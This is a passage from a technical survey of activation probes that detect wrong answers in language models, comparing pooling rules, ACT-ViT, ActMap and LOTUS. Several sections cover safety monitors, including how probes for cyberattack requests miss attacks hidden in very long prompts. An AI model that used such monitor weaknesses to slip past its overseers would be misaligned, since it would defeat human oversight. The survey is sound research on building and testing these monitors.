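$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t \qquad \text{last token: } s_T \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_t s_t$$

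$$\text{softmax: } \sum_t \alpha_t s_t, \quad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\phi}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\phi}}$$

An offset and a sigmoid then turn the result into a probability. Because the score is linear, mean pooling gives the same number whether the probe averages the token scores or scores the average hidden state. Softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and the temperature $\phi$ controls how much more. The result approaches the maximum score as $\phi$ shrinks towards zero and the mean score as $\phi$ grows. McKenzie and colleagues set $\phi$ to 5. With any of these rules, the probe has D + 1 trained parameters.

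Some researchers use "max pooling" for a different operation. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, take the largest value of each feature across tokens and then apply the probe. The resulting vector can combine values from many tokens, so it may not resemble the hidden state of any of them.

### Attention pooling

In softmax pooling, the vector $w$ determines both a token's score and how much that score counts. Attention pooling uses two vectors instead. A trained query vector $q$ sets the weights, and a trained value vector $v$ sets the scores:

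$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t + \beta t}}{\sum_k e^{q^\top h_k + \beta k}}, \qquad p = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\, v^\top h_t + b\Big)$$

This is the same idea as attention across layers, applied to tokens. The trained number $\beta$ is a position bias that gives more weight to later tokens if it is positive and to earlier tokens if it is negative. A probe can also have several heads, each with its own $q$, $v$ and $\beta$, and add their outputs. One head might then give more weight to names and another to dates. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released code for this version in 2025. With 4,096 features, one head has 8,193 parameters and eight heads have 65,544, not counting the offset.

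The fixed rules are all special cases of this formula, or limits of it:

- If $q$ and $\beta$ are zero, every token has weight $1/T$, which is mean pooling.
- As $\beta$ grows without limit, all the weight moves to the last token.
- If $q = v/\phi$ and $\beta = 0$, the formula becomes softmax pooling, and a very small $\phi$ makes it the maximum.

An attention probe with a position bias can therefore copy any of these rules as closely as needed. If it scores worse than one of them on test data, either the optimiser did not find good weights or the probe fitted chance patterns in too few training examples. The probe of McKenzie and colleagues has one head and no position bias, so it can copy a last-token probe only if the hidden states encode which token is last.

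### A four-token example

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "It is Sydney." The answer has four tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop, and each token's hidden state has two features. The first feature is high on the exact answer token, and the second carries the error signal. The hidden state is (3, 4) for "Sydney" and (0, 0) for the other three tokens.

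In the right answer, "It is Canberra.", the token "Canberra" has the values (3, −4). The word "is" has (0, 4), where the 4 is a stray high value of the kind noise produces, and the other two tokens have (0, 0). Let $w$ and $v$ select the second feature and $q$ the first, with no position bias. In the wrong answer, the weight on "Sydney" is $e^3/(e^3+3) = 0.87$, so the attention probe's score is 0.87 × 4 = 3.48.

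| Pooling rule | Score of wrong answer | Score of right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| Attention | 3.48 | −3.31 | 6.79 |

The last token fails because the example puts no information in the full stop. In a real model, attention can carry some of the signal to the full stop. The maximum fails only because of the stray value on "is". Without it, the right answer would score 0 and the difference would be 4. Softmax pooling has a similar weakness because it weights tokens by their error score, which gives the stray token a large weight.

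Adding 396 blank tokens to each answer lowers the mean score of the wrong answer from 1 to 0.01. The attention weight on "Sydney" drops from 0.87 to 0.05, because 399 other tokens now share the weight, and the attention-weighted score drops from 3.48 to 0.19. To restore the old weight, the query would have to give "Sydney" a score of 7.9 instead of 3. Training on short answers doesn't require an attention probe to learn such a large score. Blank tokens don't affect the maximum, although in practice each extra token adds to the chance of a stray high value.

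### Covariance pooling

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, also test a rule that looks at pairs of features. Let $H$ be the T × D matrix of hidden states. Two trained matrices, $L$ and $R$, each reduce the D features to $k$, and the probe computes

$$C = \frac{1}{T}(HL)^\top (HR)$$

Each of the $k \times k$ entries in $C$ is the product of two learned features, averaged over the tokens. A linear classifier takes all the entries as input. $C$ describes the tokens of a single answer, whereas the covariance matrix used in EigenScore compares several sampled answers.

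If $M$ holds the classifier's weights, the classifier's output is the plain average over tokens of the quadratic score $h_t^\top L M R^\top h_t$. Covariance pooling therefore weighs all tokens equally but can respond to two features that occur together. In the four-token example, the product of the two features is 12 for "Sydney", −12 for "Canberra" and 0 for everything else, including the stray "is". The averages are 3 and −3, so the method separates the answers without choosing any tokens. But because it averages, a single wrong token counts for less as the answer gets longer.

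It also needs many more parameters. Sarfati and colleagues use $k = 64$, which means 528,384 weights for a model with 4,096 features, compared with 8,192 for one attention head without a position bias.

### Errors in short answers and forecasts

A probe doesn't need to learn token weights if its training data marks which tokens are wrong. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) took this approach for three tasks in which the output has to stick to a given source. The training data marked wrong spans in model-written text and in reference texts that people had edited to contain errors. The probes beat an expert human annotator at judging whole responses, and matched or beat the annotator at marking spans on two of the three tasks. However, the probes worked poorly on other tasks, and those trained on edited errors worked poorly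 on natural ones. Marking spans is also slow. When each answer has only one label, the probe has to learn which tokens matter.

A probe may not need to learn which tokens to weigh when the answers are supplied. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared three fixed rules for weighing tokens on right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, using linear probes at a layer chosen in advance. The figures are AUROCs.

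| Model | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | 0.950 | 0.865 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.868 |

The last token outperforms the mean only slightly, and for Qwen the difference is not statistically significant. The poor results for the maximum are weak evidence about max pooling in general, because Sadeghi and Becker fitted the probe's direction on last tokens and then applied it to every token. The probe was therefore never trained on harmless middle tokens. They acknowledge this and did not test a direction fitted on all positions.

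In a Gemma-2B test by Suresh and colleagues on short answers that the model wrote itself, their best 20-token probe slightly outscored CLAP. Extra tokens may be at least as useful as extra layers for such answers, but the test doesn't isolate the gain from either.

Sarfati and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of mean, attention and covariance pooling. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events, and a language model judged whether each forecast had come true. They trained all three kinds of probe on each of the 36 layers, at seven cut-off points from the start to the end of the model's reasoning. The test set had 302 questions with ten answers each. Covariance pooling did best, with an AUROC of 0.756 at layer 21, compared with 0.747 for an attention probe at layer 20.

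The probes differed more clearly in calibration. A probe is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives a 70% chance of being right, about 70% are right. The attention probes were consistently overconfident, while the covariance probe's probabilities were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. Sarfati and colleagues did not recalibrate any of the probes. Recalibration might remove much of this difference, and it would not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

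Pooling had little room to improve these forecasts, because probes that read only the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Such a probe gives all ten answers to a question the same score, so the score can only reflect how hard the question is. The same paper's results on other models don't favour one pooling rule either. On GLM-4.7-Flash, mean pooling scored 0.768 and the best covariance probe scored 0.790, though the second figure may partly reflect picking the best of many probes. On GLM-4.5-Air, the researchers' chosen probe used attention and scored 0.783.

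On competition maths problems, a last-token probe that reads the token just before the final answer did best on validation data. It scored 0.894 on Qwen3-8B and 0.929 on a further-trained version. Solutions in this format mark where the final answer begins, so the probe can always read the same point without having to find it.

### Long answers with a few wrong tokens

Pooling should help most on long answers, because one can contain an error even when most of its tokens are fine. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tests this on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. Models with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters wrote answers that averaged 188 to 241 tokens under a 256-token limit and 391 to 983 tokens under a 1,024-token limit.

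Four detectors read all the tokens: mean pooling, max pooling, and two versions of HaMI, a detector that learns which tokens to select. All four beat both probes that read a fixed position in all six combinations of model and length limit. Max pooling was best in every case. With Mistral-Nemo, its lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 points under the shorter limit to 12.1 under the longer one.

A calculation shows why taking the maximum can work so much better than averaging. Suppose that an answer has 100 tokens with independent, normally distributed scores, and that an error raises the score of one token by three standard deviations. The average scores of correct and incorrect answers then differ by only 0.3 standard deviations of the average, which gives an AUROC of 0.58. Taking the maximum gives about 0.80. If the error instead raises every token's score by 0.3 standard deviations, averaging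 gives 0.98 and taking the maximum only about 0.70. Real token scores are correlated, so the exact numbers will differ, but the better rule depends on how many tokens the error affects.

Some evidence suggests that the signal of an error is very localised. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* cites a result by Snel and Oh (2025) on RAGTruth, a dataset in which wrong spans are marked. The entropy of the model's output probabilities detected the first token of a wrong span with an AUROC near 0.8, but was close to chance on later tokens of the same span. Even a long false statement might therefore have only one informative token. The result only covers output probabilities, though, and hidden states may keep the signal for longer.

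The LongFact results are weaker evidence against learned weights than they look, because the training sets contained few errors. Under the longer limit, the training set had only 69 wrong answers for the 12-billion-parameter model and 35 for the 70-billion-parameter model. A detector that has to learn both how to recognize an error and which tokens to weigh would probably benefit more from extra examples than max pooling would. Still, with so little data, max pooling is the better starting point for a detector for long answers.

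### Errors predicted before the answer

Learned weights have done best when the probe reads the question instead of the answer. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trains probes on the prompt's tokens to predict whether the model will answer wrongly. Attention probes consistently beat linear ones across the paper's datasets, by up to 23.1 points. The researchers say this is because the risk of an error depends on a few positions in the prompt, and uniform pooling discards this information.

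That explanation is plausible, since a single obscure name may make a question hard and the exact answer token does not exist yet. But when the researchers used the same kinds of probe to detect the model's uncertainty, attention had no advantage over mean pooling. The value of learned weights can therefore depend on what the probe is meant to detect, even when the kind of input is the same. The 23.1-point gap is also the largest in the study, and it could partly come from a poorly trained linear probe.

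### Spread-out signals and very long texts

The remaining tests use probes that detect something other than errors. They don't measure how much pooling helps with error detection, but they cover conditions that the error studies haven't tested much.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad response could cause serious harm. They trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B with conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with similar results. Attention led on the development data, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. Probes that used only the last token consistently did poorly. The researchers think this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its words, which should favor averaging. Max pooling came close to the best methods only on a set of medical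 dialogues, where the researchers suspect that a few specific words determine the label.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on much longer texts. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and then hid attack requests in long ones full of computer code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attention probes pass each hidden state through a small neural network before pooling.

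| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum for each head | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum over attention-weighted windows of 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

As in the four-token example, length dilutes the signal in averages, including those with learned weights, and makes the maximum more likely to pick up stray high scores. Averaging within short windows and then taking the maximum over the windows largely avoids both problems. Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it took 22 times the resources.

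The miss rates exaggerate how much information the attention probe loses. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short prompts, so a probe whose scores all shrink on long prompts will miss attacks even if it still ranks them above harmless ones. Such a shift would not lower its AUROC. Model answers are also far shorter than these prompts. In error detection, an attention probe trained on short answers may still fail on long ones, at least until someone resets its threshold.

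### Too few positive examples

Having few errors in the training data, as in the LongFact test, seems to hurt attention pooling more than simpler rules. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean was the strongest rule on small training sets, and that the attention and softmax probes needed a minimum amount of data to reach their best scores.

Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam, using up to 150 spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones. The attention probes had a lower AUROC than the other probes. When the researchers trained on equal numbers of each kind of email, the attention probes often caught a large share of the spam at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The unbalanced comparison may be unfair to the attention probes, because the linear probes used a loss function that gave the rare class extra weight, and the listed settings for the attention probes include no such weighting.

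Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a safety classifier will label a model's response unsafe. To let one probe work on several models, they replaced each hidden state with its angles to the hidden states of 600 reference prompts. With these features, attention pooling was much worse than mean pooling. Unsafe responses were a minority, and they suspected that this left too little training signal for the probe to learn which tokens matter. Giving the safe and unsafe classes equal weight helped substantially, but attention pooling was still worse than mean pooling overall.

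Imbalance was therefore only part of the cause. On ordinary activations from the same responses, attention pooling performed about as well as mean pooling, so the main problem seems to be combining attention with angle features. Length also mattered on one of the two datasets, where the rebalanced attention probe nearly matched the mean on short responses but fell well behind on long ones. A long response gives the probe more tokens to choose from, but also more chances to choose the wrong ones, and the probe had only 600 training prompts per dataset to learn from.

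### The optimiser and the baseline

Logistic regression on a mean or last-token vector has a convex loss, so a good optimiser reaches the best solution from any starting point. An attention probe's loss is not convex, because the query and value vectors depend on each other, and training can stop at a poor solution. EleutherAI's researchers initialise the query to zero, so tokens start with equal weight apart from any position bias. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains three attention probes from different random seeds and averages their scores, which should reduce the effect of one bad run.

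EleutherAI's own tests show how much the simpler probe's training matters. The researchers used activations from two small Gemma models to classify texts by features such as topic, sentiment and programming language. Mean pooling did better than the last token on the MOSAIC group of datasets but worse on the Neurons in a Haystack group. The researchers trained the attention probes with AdamW, which takes many small steps, and the simpler probes with LBFGS, which suits convex problems.

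On MOSAIC, an attention probe with eight heads always beat mean pooling when both were trained with AdamW. It usually still won when the mean-pooling probe was trained with LBFGS instead. With a single head, the attention probe had mixed results even against the mean-pooling probe trained with AdamW. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight.

On Neurons in a Haystack, even a single attention head improved on mean pooling, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. An attention probe can reproduce a last-token probe exactly, so when it scored lower, the cause was its training. Across both groups, attention roughly matched the fixed rule that suited each dataset. This is useful to someone who doesn't know which rule to choose, though they could also find out by comparing the rules on validation data.

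Kramár and colleagues report a more extreme case in an appendix, where they tested their probes on public datasets with no shift between training and test data, using Gemma-2 9B. On TruthfulQA, their attention probe had an AUROC of 0.94, which was 15 points above their linear probe (0.79) but only one point above logistic regression from an earlier study (0.93). They attribute their linear probe's poor result to learning rates and other settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Some of the remaining one-point gain may come from the attention probe's extra neural network.

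## Does a probe that reads every layer and every token do better?

A probe that reads every layer and token can do better, but this depends on how it processes them. On answers the model wrote itself, a vision transformer that takes the whole layer-by-token grid scores about 1.9 AUROC points higher on average than a single-position probe chosen on validation data. An ordinary neural network that takes the same grid as one long list of numbers scores 3.3 points lower than the single-position probe. Later experiments suggest that much of the grid is redundant. In one, a single layer summarised over all tokens did about as well as nine layers.

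### How ACT-ViT reads the grid

A vision transformer cuts a picture into small patches, turns each patch into a vector and lets the vectors exchange information through attention. ACT-ViT, the detector of Bar-Shalom and colleagues, does the same with the activation tensor. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 features, it works as follows:

1. **Pooling.** ACT-ViT sorts the 32 layers into eight groups of four neighbours. For each token and each feature, it keeps the largest value in the group. It cuts long answers at 100 tokens and pads short ones with zeros, so every answer becomes a grid of 8 by 100 cells with 4,096 numbers in each.
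2. **Linear adapter.** One trained matrix shrinks the vector in every cell, for example to 128 numbers. Each language model has its own adapter, because the features of different models don't correspond to one another.
3. **Patches.** ACT-ViT cuts the grid into patches. A patch can be a single cell, all eight layer groups at one token, or a block of four layer groups by two tokens. A shared linear map turns each patch into one vector.
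4. **Transformer.** The patch vectors pass through one or three transformer layers, and the output is a score for whether the answer is right.

In symbols, with $h_{\ell,t}$ for the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the first three steps are

$$P_{g,t} = \max_{\ell \in g} h_{\ell,t}, \qquad Z_{g,t} = W_M^\top P_{g,t}, \qquad x_j = E\,\text{vec}(Z_j + s) + e_j$$

The maximum runs over the layers in group $g$, separately for each feature. $W_M$ is the adapter for language model $M$, $Z_j$ is the part of the grid inside patch $j$, and $E$ is the shared linear map. The trained vectors $s$ and $e_j$ encode a cell's position within its patch and the patch's position within the grid, which the transformer needs to distinguish early tokens from late ones.

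Taking maxima over layers discards information. In the CLAP ablation, taking maxima over all 32 layers did worse than reading only the last one. ACT-ViT takes the maximum over only four neighbouring layers, whose vectors are similar, so it probably loses less. Bar-Shalom and colleagues list this step as a limitation.

Using one adapter for all 800 cells also seems reasonable, because the layers all add to the same residual stream and the language model applies the same weights to every token. A feature should therefore mean roughly the same thing everywhere in the grid.

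### ACT-ViT against a single-position probe

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested three models on five datasets, each with 8,000 answers for training and 2,000 for validation. Their baseline is the best single-position probe among those at the first three and last three tokens. They used validation data to choose the probe's layer, token and penalty strength, and to choose ACT-ViT's settings from 24 combinations.

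The table compares the probe with the version of ACT-ViT that had the same training data as the probe, one dataset from one model. It shows ACT-ViT's lead in AUROC points.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | +3.7 | +1.6 | +7.5 | +4.3 |
| TriviaQA | +3.4 | +3.2 | +3.9 | +3.5 |
| Film casts | +3.9 | −0.4 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
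| Film-review sentiment | 0.0 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| HotpotQA with supporting documents | −1.0 | −0.6 | +1.4 | −0.1 |

ACT-ViT leads in 11 of the 15 pairs of model and dataset, and by 1.9 points on average. When the researchers trained a version of ACT-ViT on all 15 pairs together with three random seeds, its scores had standard deviations of up to 0.6 points. Four of the differences in the table are smaller than that, so they don't mean much. ACT-ViT leads in 10 of the other 11 pairs.

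The gains are largest on TriviaQA and on HotpotQA without documents, where the model answers from memory. This is probably because the exact answer can appear anywhere in the response, while the baseline reads only the first three and last three tokens. Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct by first locating the exact answer token and then probing it. ACT-ViT scores 0.834 on the same model and dataset without that first step. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of questions, but it is consistent with ACT-ViT finding the informative token by itself.

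On film-review sentiment, the single-position probe already scores between 0.936 and 0.976, which leaves little room for improvement. The lack of improvement on HotpotQA with documents is harder to explain, because the probe scores only 0.67 to 0.75 there.

Two of the baseline scores differ between tables of the same paper. The probe for Mistral on HotpotQA scores 79.88 in the main results but 82.69 in a later table on adapting ACT-ViT to a new model. The score of 79.88 is for the third token of the answer and 82.69 is for the first, so the two tables seem to choose the token position differently. With the higher score, ACT-ViT's lead for this model and dataset falls from 3.7 points to 0.9. The probe for Llama on TriviaQA scores 81.09 in the main results and 80.13 in the later table.

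These discrepancies barely change the overall result. Even if the probe always used whichever of the six token positions scored best on the test data, which a real user could not do, ACT-ViT would lead in 11 of the 15 pairs, by 1.7 points on average.

It's less clear whether the gain comes from the extra layers or the extra tokens. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried smaller grids with Qwen on HotpotQA. Pooling to four layer groups and 20 token positions, a tenth of the cells, still gave an AUROC of about 86, compared with 88.0 for the full grid and 80.6 for the probe. But even the smallest grid had several layer groups and many tokens, so these tests don't separate the two effects. Testing a version of ACT-ViT that reads all the tokens at one layer would have been more informative.

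### The same grid, flattened

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also trained a plain multi-layer perceptron on the pooled grid, using the same numbers as ACT-ViT but joined end to end. Trained on one dataset at a time, it scores below the single-position probe in 14 of the 15 pairs, and by 3.3 points on average across all 15. The exception is again Qwen on HotpotQA, where it scores 2.0 points higher. It scores below ACT-ViT in every pair, by 5.2 points on average.

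The number of weights probably explains much of this. The flattened grid has 8 × 100 × 4,096 = 3,276,800 numbers. If the perceptron's first layer has 128 units, that layer needs about 419 million weights, which must be learned from 8,000 answers. ACT-ViT's adapter also reduces each hidden state to 128 numbers, but it uses the same 524,288 weights in all 800 cells. The perceptron in effect has a separate adapter for every cell, so learning that a pattern at the twelfth token suggests an error doesn't help it recognize the same pattern at the thirteenth.

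In *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out with Deep Learning on Structured Data*, Fabrizio Frasca and Guy Bar-Shalom, two of ACT-ViT's designers, argue that a detector should be built to match the structure of its input. So they treat activations as images, attention scores as graphs and output probabilities as sequences.

The perceptron's poor result shows that a detector needs to share weights across the grid or shrink the grid first, but not that it has to treat the grid as an image. A better control would have kept the shared adapter and replaced only the transformer with a perceptron.

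### Training on many datasets and models

ACT-ViT's main results come from a version trained on all 15 pairs together, with one adapter per language model and a shared transformer. It scores 1.1 points higher on average than the versions trained on one dataset, and does better in 12 of the 15 pairs. Its total lead over the single-position probe is therefore about 3.1 points, and roughly a third of that comes from the additional training data.

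The extra data helps most on HotpotQA with documents, where it adds 2.9 points on average and reverses two comparisons in which the probe had scored slightly higher. It adds only 0.2 points on average to the flattened perceptron, which has no adapters to align the features of different models.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues fitted the single-position probe to each dataset separately, so it couldn't benefit from extra data in this way. It can't easily use answers from another language model, but it could have trained on the same model's answers across all five datasets. The joint version's lead therefore overstates what a user would gain just by reading the whole grid.

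Joint training also didn't help in a later test. Sharma and colleagues ran both versions on answers they collected from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. The joint version scored 2.2 to 5.1 points lower than the separate ones in all four combinations of model and dataset they report. They don't investigate the cause, but their datasets vary greatly in size, so the largest might have dominated the joint training.

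### Five ways to read one grid

The flattened perceptron is only one alternative to ACT-ViT. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five probes that all start from the same grid of 32 layers by 96 tokens. Llama-2-7B answered questions about short passages from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. Another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, judged whether the passage supported each answer. The test set had 5,000 answers not used to train the probes or choose between them.

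| Probe | How it reads the grid | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full average | Averages all 3,072 hidden states into one vector, then applies a small network | 0.756 | 0.744 |
| Layer by layer | Averages the tokens in each layer, scores each layer, then adds the scores | 0.800 | 0.807 |
| Attention across layers | Combines the layers at each token using trained queries, then applies a transformer to the tokens | 0.828 | 0.829 |
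| Flat transformer | Lets every cell attend to every other cell | 0.852 | 0.849 |
| Hierarchical transformer | Applies a transformer to the tokens in each layer, then another to the 32 layer summaries | 0.849 | 0.858 |

Probes that keep the layers separate score 6 points higher than probes that average everything, and the best probes, which also keep the tokens separate, score another 5 points higher. Averaging everything mixes the informative cells with thousands of others and cancels any signal that points in opposite directions in different layers. The extra capacity of the larger probes may explain part of these gains, since the study didn't match the number of trained weights.

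The two best probes are too close to rank, and their order reverses between cross-validation and the test set, but the hierarchical one needs much less computation. The flat transformer compares every cell with every other, about 9.4 million pairs. The hierarchical probe compares tokens only within a layer and then compares the layer summaries, about 296,000 pairs in total. Either probe takes a few thousandths of a second per answer, while the language model takes 4.3 seconds to write one, so the difference matters more for training than for use.

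The full-average probe also shows that a smaller input doesn't always prevent overfitting. Its input is 4,096 numbers per answer, far fewer than any of the others. When Salehmohamed and colleagues ran all five probes on the pool of answers used for training, it scored the highest, 0.953, although it was the worst on the test set. The hierarchical transformer scored 0.895 on the training pool and less than 4 points lower on the test set.

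The comparison has no single-layer or single-token baseline, so it can't show that a probe needs the whole grid. The score rose from 0.744 to 0.858, but the method that scored 0.744 is a poor way to read hidden states, and a logistic regression on one well-chosen layer might have scored much higher. The dataset may also make the task easier than it looks, because the correct response is to decline when the passage doesn't contain the answer. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting whether the model declined, and one hidden state near the end of the answer might be enough for that.

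### Shrinking the grid before classifying it

If the flattened perceptron fails because its input is too large, it should do better on a smaller one. *ActMap* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026) provides a test, because it compresses the grid with fixed rules before any training on labels. It first averages blocks of neighbouring features to reduce each hidden state to 128 numbers. It then replaces each feature's values across the answer with twelve statistics, such as the average in each quarter of the answer, the final value, the maximum, the standard deviation and the slope. The resulting map has 12 × 32 × 128 = 49,152 numbers, whatever the length of the answer.

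Dardini and Calegari compared ActMap with ACT-ViT on three models and four datasets, repeating the full search over ACT-ViT's 24 settings for each model-dataset pair. The average AUROC was 0.825 for ActMap and 0.823 for ACT-ViT, although ACT-ViT's input is 67 times larger. ActMap scored higher on seven of the twelve pairs and ACT-ViT on five, with differences of up to 5 points in either direction.

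They then compared classifiers on the same map, using Qwen3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. Logistic regression scored 0.877, a vision transformer 0.886, and a perceptron with as many weights as the transformer 0.892. The perceptron did slightly better than the transformer here, although it was by far the worst choice on ACT-ViT's grid. One likely reason is that the input is smaller. Another is that Dardini and Calegari had about 38,000 training answers for this dataset, nearly five times as many as Bar-Shalom and colleagues. In either case, the transformer seems to have an advantage mainly when the input is huge and there are few training examples.

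Much of the map was unnecessary. A version with only the end-of-answer statistics (the last hidden state and the average of the last eight) scored 0.879, compared with 0.886 for the full map. On news summaries of up to 384 tokens, the smaller version scored 0.705 and the full map 0.704. Blanking out any one region of the full map lowered the score by at most 0.013, so other regions must contain much of the same information.

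This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the last token misses much of the signal. But the reduced map still covers all the layers, and an average over the last eight tokens may well include the exact answer on TriviaQA, where whole answers have at most 32 tokens. The summaries are a better test of whether a detector needs the earlier tokens, but all the detectors did poorly on them.

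Dardini and Calegari conclude that the signal lies in the structure across layers and features. Their main evidence is that a single vector, the final layer's hidden states averaged over all tokens, scored only 0.754. Both the use of the last layer and the averaging make this a weak baseline. They did not test a layer chosen on validation data, so the 13-point gap is little evidence that combining layers helps.

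Their other evidence is that shuffling the features before averaging them in blocks reduced the score to 0.713. This is puzzling because the order of features in a language model is arbitrary, so any fixed shuffle should produce blocks about as good as the originals. A drop that large would make more sense if the shuffle differed from answer to answer, which would prevent the classifier from learning what any block means.

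### LOTUS

LOTUS, a detector from Sharma and colleagues, also compresses the grid before using any labels, but it learns the compression from data. It reads layers 15 to 23 at every token of the answer.

The first step removes the token axis by computing three summaries for each layer:

$$C_\ell = \max_t h_{\ell,t}, \qquad S_\ell = \big(Q_{95}(h_{\ell,t}),\, Q_{5}(h_{\ell,t})\big), \qquad V_\ell = \big(Q_{95}(\Delta_{\ell,t}),\, Q_{5}(\Delta_{\ell,t})\big)$$

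Here $Q_{95}$ and $Q_5$ are the 95th and 5th percentiles over the tokens, taken separately for each feature, and $\Delta_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell+1,t} - h_{\ell,t}$ is the change in a token's hidden state from one layer to the next. The maximum can pick up a spike at a single token wherever it occurs, while the percentiles depend less on any one token in a long answer. LOTUS then rescales every entry and clips extreme values, because a few very large features of the residual stream would otherwise dominate the next step.

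That step is a Tucker-2 decomposition, which compresses a table along its rows and columns separately. For Llama, the maxima form a table $X$ with nine rows, one per layer, and 4,096 columns, one per feature. LOTUS computes

$$G = U_L^\top X\, U_F$$

The matrix $U_L$ mixes the nine layers into five combinations, and $U_F$ mixes the 4,096 features into 64, so the result $G$ has 5 × 64 = 320 numbers. Both matrices are the same for all answers. LOTUS chooses them to preserve as much of the variation in the training tables as possible, without using information about which answers are wrong. The percentiles add another 320 numbers and the differences add 256, for a total of 896. A random forest of 200 decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is wrong.

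Compressing the two axes separately uses far fewer parameters than ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which treats each table as one long vector. For Llama, the matrices for all three summaries have about 1.3 million entries, while PCA needs 52 million to produce the same number of features. The two methods are about equally accurate, so the advantage of separate compression is its smaller size and lower computation.

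Sharma and colleagues compared LOTUS with ACT-ViT on two models and four question-answering datasets. The models wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers split the data by question, so all ten answers stayed on the same side of the split. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100. The last column, from an appendix, shows results with logistic regression in place of the random forest.

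| Model and dataset | ACT-ViT | LOTUS | LOTUS with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 79.1 | 79.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 85.4 | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 92.8 | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA | 82.8 | 87.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 83.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 89.1 | 89.2 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 87.8 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
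| Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA | 79.4 | 82.5 | 77.0 |

LOTUS is ahead in six of the eight settings, though two of those leads are under 0.2 points. ACT-ViT is ahead in both settings on TriviaQA, by far the largest dataset. Only questions that the model answered correctly at least once are eligible for training. With Qwen, TriviaQA has 6,316 of these, while the other three datasets have between 302 and 666 each. One would expect this pattern if ACT-ViT, which learns its own compression from the labels, needs more labels than LOTUS.

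LOTUS's lead over ACT-ViT depends heavily on the classifier, so the compression alone doesn't explain it. With logistic regression (last column), LOTUS beats ACT-ViT in only one setting, although it uses the same 896 input features as with the random forest. The random forest scores 4 to 10 points higher than logistic regression on the three smaller datasets, but slightly lower on TriviaQA. A plausible reason is that logistic regression overfits the smaller datasets. A dataset with 302 usable questions leaves about 226 for training, and the ten answers to each are often similar, so there may well be fewer independent examples than features. Logistic regression also tends to do better on the smaller datasets when it gets only one of the three summaries.

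ACT-ViT had two possible disadvantages in this comparison. Sharma and colleagues used one fixed configuration for it instead of searching over 24, though they also used fixed settings for LOTUS. They also reduced ACT-ViT's grid from 100 token positions to 20 because the answers were short. Restoring the 100 positions raised its score with Qwen by 0.3 points on TruthfulQA and 1.2 on TyDiQA, but it still scored below LOTUS.

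LOTUS beats ACT-ViT on within-question AUROC in three of the four settings tested and trails by 0.8 points in the fourth, so its lead doesn't come merely from recognising hard questions.

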